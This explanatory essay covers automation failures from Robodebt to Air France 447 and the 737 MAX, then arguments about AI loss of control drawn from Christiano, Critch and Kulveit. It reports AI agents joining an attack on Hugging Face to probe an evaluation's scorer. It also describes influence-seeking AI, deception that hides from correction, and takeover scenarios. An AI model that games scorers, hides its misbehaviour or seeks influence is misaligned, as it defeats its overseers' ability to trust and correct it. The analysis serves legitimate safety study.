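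However, human errors vary more than a program's. Before Robodebt, an officer who misjudged one file might get the next one right, and the person concerned could explain the problem over the phone. A program with a wrong rule applies it to every file. Even if the program makes fewer mistakes overall, they are more likely to happen all at once.

### Staged release, random audits and hidden tests

Staged release means sending a change to a small group first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. It works best against faults that are common and obvious. CrowdStrike identified and withdrew its faulty file within 78 minutes, so a trial of an hour or two on a few hundred computers would probably have caught the fault. The delay would have done little harm, because the file was for gathering information about possible new attack techniques. Delaying a file that blocks an attack under way could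 do real damage. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 computers has a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a full release to 8.5 million would crash about 850. Staged release also does little against faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as the one in Microsoft's gateway fix.

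Random audits are better suited to harm that is widespread but hard to see from inside the organisation. If one Robodebt notice in ten was wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in 30,000. A few officers could have checked 100 files from each week's batch of 20,000. But they would have had to compare the debts with payslips or employers' records, because only recalculating the averages would have made nearly all the debts look correct.

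The third option is to use tests that the builder can't see. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add new tests without saying what they would be. Since 2017, European regulators have required new types of car to pass a test on the road. A carmaker can still recognise some features of a road test, but because the journeys are unpredictable, it is much harder to design a car that is clean only during the test.

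Secrecy is less appropriate when the check applies to people. Someone accused of owing money needs to know the rule to show that it is wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also suggested a public body to audit automated decisions. A government can publish its rules without revealing which cases it will audit.

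In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Australian legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems. Robodebt's designers needed to minimise contact with staff to achieve the savings they had promised, so an audit that sent thousands of cases back to officers would have threatened the scheme's purpose.

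## Why people often cannot take over when automation fails

Designers of automated systems often count on a person to take over when the software fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that person may be unable to help. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever was too hard to automate. The operators also have to watch a machine that almost never goes wrong, and when they do have to act, they face the most difficult parts of the job without the practice that the easy parts used to give them.

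Skills fade without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners kept overshooting. An expert who has only monitored the automation for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never learn to do it that way.

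An expert may also not know what the system is doing at the moment. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, there is rarely time for that. Operators can't solve this by watching constantly, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

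Automation can hide a fault as it develops. For example, a controller that pumps in more water to make up for a leak keeps the level normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore thought automatic systems should fail obviously, so that people notice, rather than degrade gracefully.

People also come to over-trust a system that has worked well for a long time, and stop checking it. They may have no good way to check it anyway. If a company installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, its operators have little basis for overruling the computer.

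Finally, people may have too little time to take over. Bainbridge argued that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A system can shut itself down if stopping causes little loss, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control.

### Air France 447

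On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

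| Minutes and seconds since the autopilot disconnected | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | The copilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display is correct again. The aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
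| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many failure messages that appeared that night. They had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where airliners normally use the autopilot, so the problem was more a lack of training than a loss of skill.

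They also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. No message showed that the airspeeds disagreed, and one copilot was unaware of the climb while he read out the messages that did appear. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he had not seen the climb and didn't recognise the stall.

The copilots may have trusted some instruments too much and others too little. The BEA thought the copilot who was flying had probably followed guidance bars on his display, which at times pointed upwards. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft couldn't stall. That was true only while certain automatic protections were working, and the aircraft lost them when its computers rejected the airspeed readings.

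The design of the stall warning made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

All three airspeed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was already stalling. The pilots could very probably have got through that minute by keeping pitch and thrust roughly unchanged.

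The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise and found that the crews had kept control without ever carrying out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Because these crews had kept control, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the existing procedure an adequate safeguard and did not see that crews weren't using it.

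AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeal court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" in May 2026, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The BEA, which does not assign blame, listed the copilots' actions among the causes, and any account of the crash probably has to include them. But the companies were relying on crews to respond in a way that crews in earlier incidents had not.

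### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Air France 447 the automation disconnected and the crew had to fly the aircraft themselves. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft an automatic system kept acting on false information, and the crews had to work out what it was doing and stop it.

Albright (2019), a writer on aviation safety, explains that the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing's angle was too steep. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Albright's website, Code7700, most older stall-prevention systems compare two sensors and stop acting if their readings conflict.

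Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had been set incorrectly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed the controls to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence, killing 157 people.

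Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond to such a fault within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that this assumption, combined with the repeated MCAS commands, was wrong. The pilots took longer, and Boeing had not examined what would happen if false commands kept coming.

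The faulty sensor also set off other warnings. A pilot who can recognise one fault in three seconds may need much longer to identify it among several alerts. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, criticised safety assessments that assumed how pilots would respond without clearly considering several alerts at once. According to a passage from its report in Aerospace America, the alerts in the two accidents did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately.

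The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed. That crew landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but they did not record that they had cut it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the next crew had to discover the problem for themselves. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying, and they switched the power back on.

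Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it detects a steep angle. Pilots now have fewer false commands to deal with, however quickly they react.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong, without checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested it with 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded 97 percent of the time. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

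Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group graded about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's score fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better overall without suggestions.

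People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on both errors and notes that the detailed explanations designers add to help people judge an AI's advice can overload users and make them more likely to accept that advice.

### Doctors, pilots and programmers without practice

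Evidence that AI weakens professional skill is newer and less certain. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but used it only for some examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after.

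A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, because a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods it compared. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with the AI was 25.3 percent, also below the original rate, although such tools usually raise detection. This could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something.

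Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) compared the hand skills and thinking skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decline, so the results support only part of her argument. The weaknesses in thinking skills are still serious, because a crew has to recognise a failure before it can respond.

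Her worry about later generations now has some experimental support. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar code library, and randomly chose which ones could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who used the AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed to supervise AI-written code. The experiment covered only one session of learning, so it does not show whether the gap would persist or whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

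### When everyone needs help at once

Even when fallback staff are skilled and alert, there may be too few of them. Companies usually base the number they employ on how often they need them on ordinary days, when failures are mostly independent. A common-cause failure requires all of them at once.

Suppose a company runs 1,200 driverless cars. Each car asks for help about once an hour, and a person takes a minute to answer. On average about 20 cars need help at any moment, and 35 staff can meet demand more than 99.9 percent of the time. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and every car asks for help about once every three minutes of driving. The staff can answer only 35 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 34 minutes and spends 30 of those minutes waiting. Answering promptly would take around 300 staff.

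Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo said three days later that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

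Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That may be plenty on most days. Waymo's account of the power cut did not include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't calculate how many assistants it would have needed.

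CrowdStrike's faulty update overwhelmed technicians in much the same way, since many of them suddenly had thousands of computers to repair.

### Less manual skill and less harm

Automation can weaken people's skills and still reduce total harm. Suppose crews flying by hand get into serious trouble on 10 flights in a million and fail to recover in a tenth of those cases, causing one crash per million flights. If automation reduces serious trouble to one flight in a million, the crash rate falls to one per two million flights even if out-of-practice crews fail to recover half the time. The long improvement in airline safety is consistent with this, though automation was only one of its causes.

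Waymo's record also supports the argument. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) estimated that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That benefit outweighs a traffic jam during a power cut. The comparison could change if a shared fault made many cars drive dangerously instead of stopping, and years of ordinary driving provide little evidence about such a rare event.

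Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials of colonoscopy and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 percent of patients with AI and 36 percent without it. If the Polish decline of six points is real and applies elsewhere, a clinic that adopted AI would still find more adenomas overall unless it had to work without AI more than half the time. This comparison is rough because the trials involved different patients from the Polish study and were mostly too short to reveal a loss of skill.

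### Drills and manual practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. This keeps pilots' skills in use at little risk if they choose a quiet moment. But it doesn't prepare them for an emergency at high altitude, where regulations generally require the autopilot. The BEA therefore recommended regular, compulsory exercises in manual flying near a stall, including at high altitude.

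Pilots can practise more dangerous situations in simulators, but they often know what is coming. Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies, including a stall, both in the familiar form used in training and in less predictable forms. The pilots responded quickly and correctly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and varied much more. In a small simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new surprise than pilots trained with predictable ones.

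Even a varied drill can't include a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore thought trainers should teach general strategies and give people practice in solving problems. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience at work. This training is hard to defend in a budget because the system's good record makes it look unnecessary.

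Drills do little about saturation, because 35 people can't do the work of 300, however well trained they are. A company can keep more staff on call, design its machines to stop somewhere harmless, or let them act without human approval. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions.

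## Whether AI could cause such a failure across society

Waymo let its cars decide more for themselves because its staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes what could happen if institutions across society handed over decisions in this way. Society could lose control slowly while most measures showed success, and this might end in a sudden breakdown. He thinks this is more likely than the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and seizes power.

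Christiano tells this as a story, but it contains an argument with roughly these steps:

1. AI gets better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure faster than at pursuing goals they can't.
2. Companies, governments and other institutions come to depend on AI that pursues measurable proxies.
3. As these systems become more complex, people get worse at noticing and correcting a proxy that has come apart from its goal.
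4. People gradually lose their influence over where society is heading.
5. Society also becomes unable to recover if many automated systems fail together.
6. A shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, makes many of them fail together.
7. People lose control permanently.

The scenario's first four steps happen slowly and the last three happen suddenly. Only the last three are a brittle failure, but the first four could hide the warning signs of that failure because the figures people watch would keep improving.

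In the sudden part, Christiano also assumes that some AI systems seek influence and cooperate with people only while this helps them get it. That would give the systems a reason to fail at the same time and explain why people couldn't simply rebuild afterwards. Without this premise, steps 5 and 6 describe an enormous common-cause failure that also spreads, and step 7 needs some other support. Christiano says the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards.

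In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Goals that are easy to measure

An AI system can learn to win votes for a candidate by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help voters decide whether the candidate deserves to win, because nobody can score the result. Christiano draws the same contrast between other goals, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Institutions already tend to favour the measurable goal, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

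There is good evidence that optimising a proxy can damage the goal, both from experiments on reward models and from English hospitals that used no AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses an American program that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their healthcare as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had introduced it.

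This case supports step 1 but counts against step 3. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 and also worked with the program's maker on a better proxy, which removed 84 percent of the bias by their measure.

It is less clear that AI will improve faster at measurable goals than at others. Measurement is only one limit on machine learning. A country's economic output is easy to measure, for example, but provides only a few hundred data points to learn from. Developers also train language models on people's judgements of whole answers, which reflect qualities that no simple statistic measures. One reply is that limits other than measurement will probably shrink as AI improves, while training a system towards something that nobody can score will remain hard.

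One commenter on Christiano's essay thought that people would use AI to improve their own reasoning. If they did, they might get better at judging what they can't measure, which would weaken steps 1 and 3. Nobody has measured whether society's ability to pursue what it can measure is growing faster than its ability to pursue what it can't, so step 1 is an extrapolation from a well-documented weakness of proxies.

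### Would people notice and correct bad metrics?

Sceptics of Christiano's scenario think people usually apply a new technology too widely, soon find out where it fails, and stop using it there. A somewhat reassuring example is that of the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method of optimisation in 1947 and later had a computer plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up on planning his diet by computer and ate sensibly.

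But Dantzig saw the menu before he ate anything, and anyone could tell it was absurd. People have less chance to notice a mistake if a system acts without asking them and its results look good. Christiano imagines a police force that makes citizens feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. His defenders add that the scenario is about an economy run mostly by AI, which has no precedent. That is fair, but it also means history can't provide much support for the scenario.

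People don't always correct a bad measure after noticing it. Newspapers reported Robodebt's errors within months, but the scheme ran for years. People may also change a measure in the wrong direction. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

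When people discovered the truth, they usually had a source of information that the organisation under pressure did not control. Volkswagen could not influence the portable equipment in West Virginia's test cars, and English hospitals did not write the patients' survey answers. Step 3 requires such sources to disappear or become unreliable. Christiano thinks this will happen because checking the systems will eventually be too complex for people, who will hand the job to other systems that also pursue something measurable. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he said that AI systems would do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to worry about that arrangement but doesn't show that every independent check will disappear.

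Markets and law also help correct failures, since customers can leave a company that cheats them and courts can punish it. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in 2019 that principal-agent research, which studies people who hire others to act for them, does not show that employers do worse with more capable agents. He gave the example of a rich child who needs someone to manage an estate and would not obviously be better off with a less capable manager. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same research in 2020 and concluded that it provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. For example, its models usually assume that courts can enforce contracts, and they rarely include agents much more capable than their employers.

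Christiano answered that AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, but that they also care about their share of influence over the future. The slow part of the failure could therefore happen while incomes rise and customers are satisfied. This makes the claim harder to test, and the outcome less clearly a catastrophe for anyone who mainly cares about living well.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider the broader objection that institutions will adapt. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as they developed standards and regulators. They accept this as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, but point out that it shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will do so in time. Christiano adds that a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, so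 recognising the problem might not be enough. That pressure is real, though countries have agreed to limit some weapons despite it.

### Failing together, past the point of recovery

In the sudden part of Christiano's scenario, a shock first takes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and they start to fail. Their failures make conditions stranger for the other systems, so more of them fail, and frightened people make further mistakes.

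Failures have spread this way on a small scale, as when Waymo's waiting cars added to congestion in San Francisco, or when trading programs withdrew during the Flash Crash. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this spread from a shared weakness that disables several services at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did, though they note that both can occur together. Shared weaknesses would be more likely if a whole society relied on a few AI models, although some simulated investors built on identical models acted differently from one another when the situation was ambiguous.

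No society has yet had an automation failure from which it could not recover. After the Iberian blackout, for example, Spain's operators restored the transmission grid by about four the next morning. They drew on power lines to France and Morocco, and on power plants that can start without outside electricity. Step 5 would require a society to have lost reserves like these in most essential services at once, with no neighbour able to help.

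Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even a very severe disaster is not evidence of permanent loss. Someone who predicts permanent loss has to explain why the surviving people, knowledge and institutions could not rebuild. They separate the two questions in a formula. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and Q the chance of avoiding permanent loss if C happens. Then

P(permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C)

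Permanent loss here means human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a lasting loss of people's ability to shape their future. This last category includes a gradual loss of control without any disaster.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and says nothing about how large the risk is, but it helps prevent a mistake. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and people would recover from nine in ten of them, so the first term is 1 percent. New safeguards then prevent most of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the others. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1.5 percent, made up of 1 percent recoverable and 0.5 percent permanent. Q has dropped from 90 percent to 67 percent, which looks like a loss of resilience, yet the risk of permanent loss has halved. (All these figures are invented.)

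Preventing small failures could still have a drawback. Christiano expects that expensive precautions will be politically possible only after a clear warning, and he worries that people who are good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to warn them. This resembles the grid model in which preventing small blackouts delays the upgrades they would have prompted. The recent outages at Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike suggest that ordinary automation still produces plenty of medium-sized failures. But people learn about servers and update files from those failures, and may learn little about what an influence-seeking system would do.

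### Systems that seek influence

Christiano supports this premise by arguing that training favours whatever AI systems perform well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people will use it more widely if it does. Developers therefore can't use good results to distinguish it from a system that pursues the intended goal. Influence-seeking systems might be common, because many different goals would give a system some reason to seek influence.

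Christiano also saw a reason for optimism in the fact that training changes a system gradually, so the system may arrive at roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to gain much by seeking influence. He wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but found it very plausible that this would happen by default.

In the 2023 talk, Christiano explained how correcting bad behaviour could make it harder to detect. Suppose a developer catches a system falsifying its records and trains it not to. The system may learn to keep honest records, or to falsify them only when nobody will find out. Both avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce. He added that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before a catastrophe did.

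The evidence so far is mostly about systems that pursue scores. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They apparently did so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident supports Christiano's concern about measurable goals more directly than his premise about influence. It also shows that many AI agents can go wrong together. But these agents were all in one company's evaluation, and agents from different developers doing different jobs may behave less alike.

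In an older example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect power-ups endlessly and never finished the race. One commenter on Christiano's essay asked why the boat didn't finish, if doing what developers want is the best way to gain influence. The boat's software had no model of its developers, so it could not have tried to win their trust, though the commenter doubted that adding one would change the result. Either way, the boat's failure was easy to see, and it is weak evidence about systems that can reason about the people who supervise them.

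Another commenter argued that even influence-seeking systems might want to prevent a breakdown, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose and so would have a reason to police the others. Similarly, every national leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Someone replied that the systems might expect people to take influence back from them, or expect to gain more from the chaos than from waiting. They cited early twentieth-century China, where many military commanders became warlords in the same period without close coordination.

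The first commenter thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. The danger therefore depends on how much authority people give each system as well as on the systems' goals. People could lose control of some of that authority without any visible disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order, find that the automated forces do not carry it out, and then find that their means of responding have the same problem.

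### Losing control without hostile AI

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI technology leads to human extinction but no single person, company or AI system is the cause. In one of them, companies replace their managers and workers with AI because automated competitors are faster. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

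Critch calls the competition behind this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues regardless of who fills each role. If one company refuses to automate, a rival takes its customers.

Christiano doubted this in the discussion of Critch's essay. He argued that a company whose AI does what its shareholders want can also automate fully, produce efficiently and trade with the other companies, and he asked at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch's best answer is probably that a company can serve its shareholders and still harm everyone, including them, as polluters do. Governments can usually limit pollution if they have the will and the power, so the danger depends largely on whether people could still regulate an automated economy.

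Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this concern to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and otherwise take part. If AI can do these things more cheaply, people lose much of their bargaining power. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. These losses could also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers may spend their profits lobbying against worker protections.

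Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They tend to be less democratic, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. No country yet relies mainly on AI for its labour, so the larger claim is still an extrapolation.

| Account | How quickly people lose control | What has to be wrong with the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *What failure looks like*, slow part | Gradually | It pursues proxies that differ from what people want |
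| *What failure looks like*, sudden part | Suddenly, after a shock | Some systems seek influence for themselves |
| Critch | Gradually in the production web, faster in some of his other stories | Possibly nothing, if each system does what its operator wants |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradually | Possibly nothing, if each system does what its operator wants |

If researchers learned to make AI pursue what people really want, most of Christiano's scenario would no longer apply. Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios could still happen, because they come from competition and from people becoming unnecessary. People have more time to respond to a gradual loss than to a sudden one, but it is less obvious when they have to act.

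Kulveit's critics can make the same reply that Christiano made to Critch, that people who own companies, vote and have capable AI advisers may see the danger and act together to keep their influence. Nobody can yet test whether they would succeed, which depends on politics at least as much as on AI.

### Accident theory and AI developers

Three papers from 2026 apply the study of accidents to AI, and they disagree about how far it applies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building AI face the same pressures that Diane Vaughan found behind the *Challenger* disaster. Competition makes safety work look like delay, so people who want to wait have to prove that a release is dangerous. Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide. Outside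 oversight is weak, because the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies and have most of the expertise needed to judge them.

Drift of this kind can happen without anyone breaking the rules, so it would help explain why developers might release a system with hidden faults even if they wanted to be careful.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the comparison's limits. They chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The evidence they cite, such as researchers resigning and companies revising their safety policies, is consistent with drift but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

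The paper proposes a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. If they are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the policies should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Researchers could test this now using the published versions of each policy. The paper does not include such a test, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

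Kroll and colleagues draw on the same tradition but reject the debate about existential risk because they think talk of hypothetical future systems diverts attention from how harm arises in real ones. They apply Leveson's point that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. A benchmark score measures only the model, but the safety of a hospital that uses the model also depends on its staff, procedures and incentives. A nurse who is supposed to check a chatbot's advice may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for mistakes they lacked the time or information to catch.

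Kroll and colleagues are right that the best evidence comes from particular systems in use. But under their own theory, accidents can come from interactions between parts that nobody examined together, which is a reason to look further ahead. Interactions between different companies' AI systems fit that description, and no single company is responsible for examining them.

Sienicki and Sienicki use accident theory more cautiously than either. They cite Perrow on complex systems and Buldyrev on linked networks as evidence that local failures can spread, but say this doesn't establish that an AI failure could end in extinction or permanent collapse. They sort claims into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, each further from direct evidence than the last. By that standard, the proxy failures in step 1 and the spreading failures in step 6 are observed mechanisms,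 at a limited scale. Deep dependence on AI and the decline of correction are extrapolations, and nobody has observed a permanent loss of control or anything close to one.

The kind of failure people prepare for also matters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin recommends traditional risk management where harm follows a direct path, and methods such as Leveson's hazard analysis where it comes from feedback and unforeseen interactions. An emergency shutdown plan, for example, may help against a sudden failure but does little against a slow one that never seems urgent.

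Dangerous industries have improved mainly by learning from accidents, as airlines did from each crash. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave neither the means to recover nor a clear account of what went wrong. That would prevent the same kind of learning.

### Dependence and the ability to switch off

The sudden failure in Christiano's scenario can't happen until society depends heavily on AI. In his 2023 talk he imagined a world where AI runs factories and data centres, writes most code, makes most trades and would fight any war. He thought that if every deep-learning system in the world had failed at once and turned against people that year, "we'd probably be OK". An audience member pointed out that losing the power grid could already kill a large share of humanity, and Christiano agreed that this was plausible, so dangerous dependence on automation is older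 than modern AI.

Dependence on AI has grown since then. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) says that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents. However, an organisation can deploy an agent and still be able to manage without it. In the British survey of financial firms, very few respondents had agents with broad autonomy. This suggests that most such firms could still switch their agents off, though surveys of adoption don't measure how much work would stop if they did.

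Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an off switch may not be enough when several organisations' systems are involved, when others have already acted on the output, or when stopping would itself cause serious harm. It works well when a single system runs on known machines and nobody urgently needs that system. The FAA could halt departures during its ground stop because aircraft on the ground can wait, whereas a hospital can't pause its intensive care unit in the same way.

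A company may also keep the legal right to stop using AI after losing the practical ability. If an insurer replaces 90 of its 100 claims staff with AI and then has to switch the AI off, the remaining ten can handle only a tenth of new claims. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, the backlog will by then exceed five months' work for a full staff. A single insurer might shorten the delay by hiring from its competitors, but if they have all made the same change and have to switch off their AI at the same time, few experienced staff will be available.

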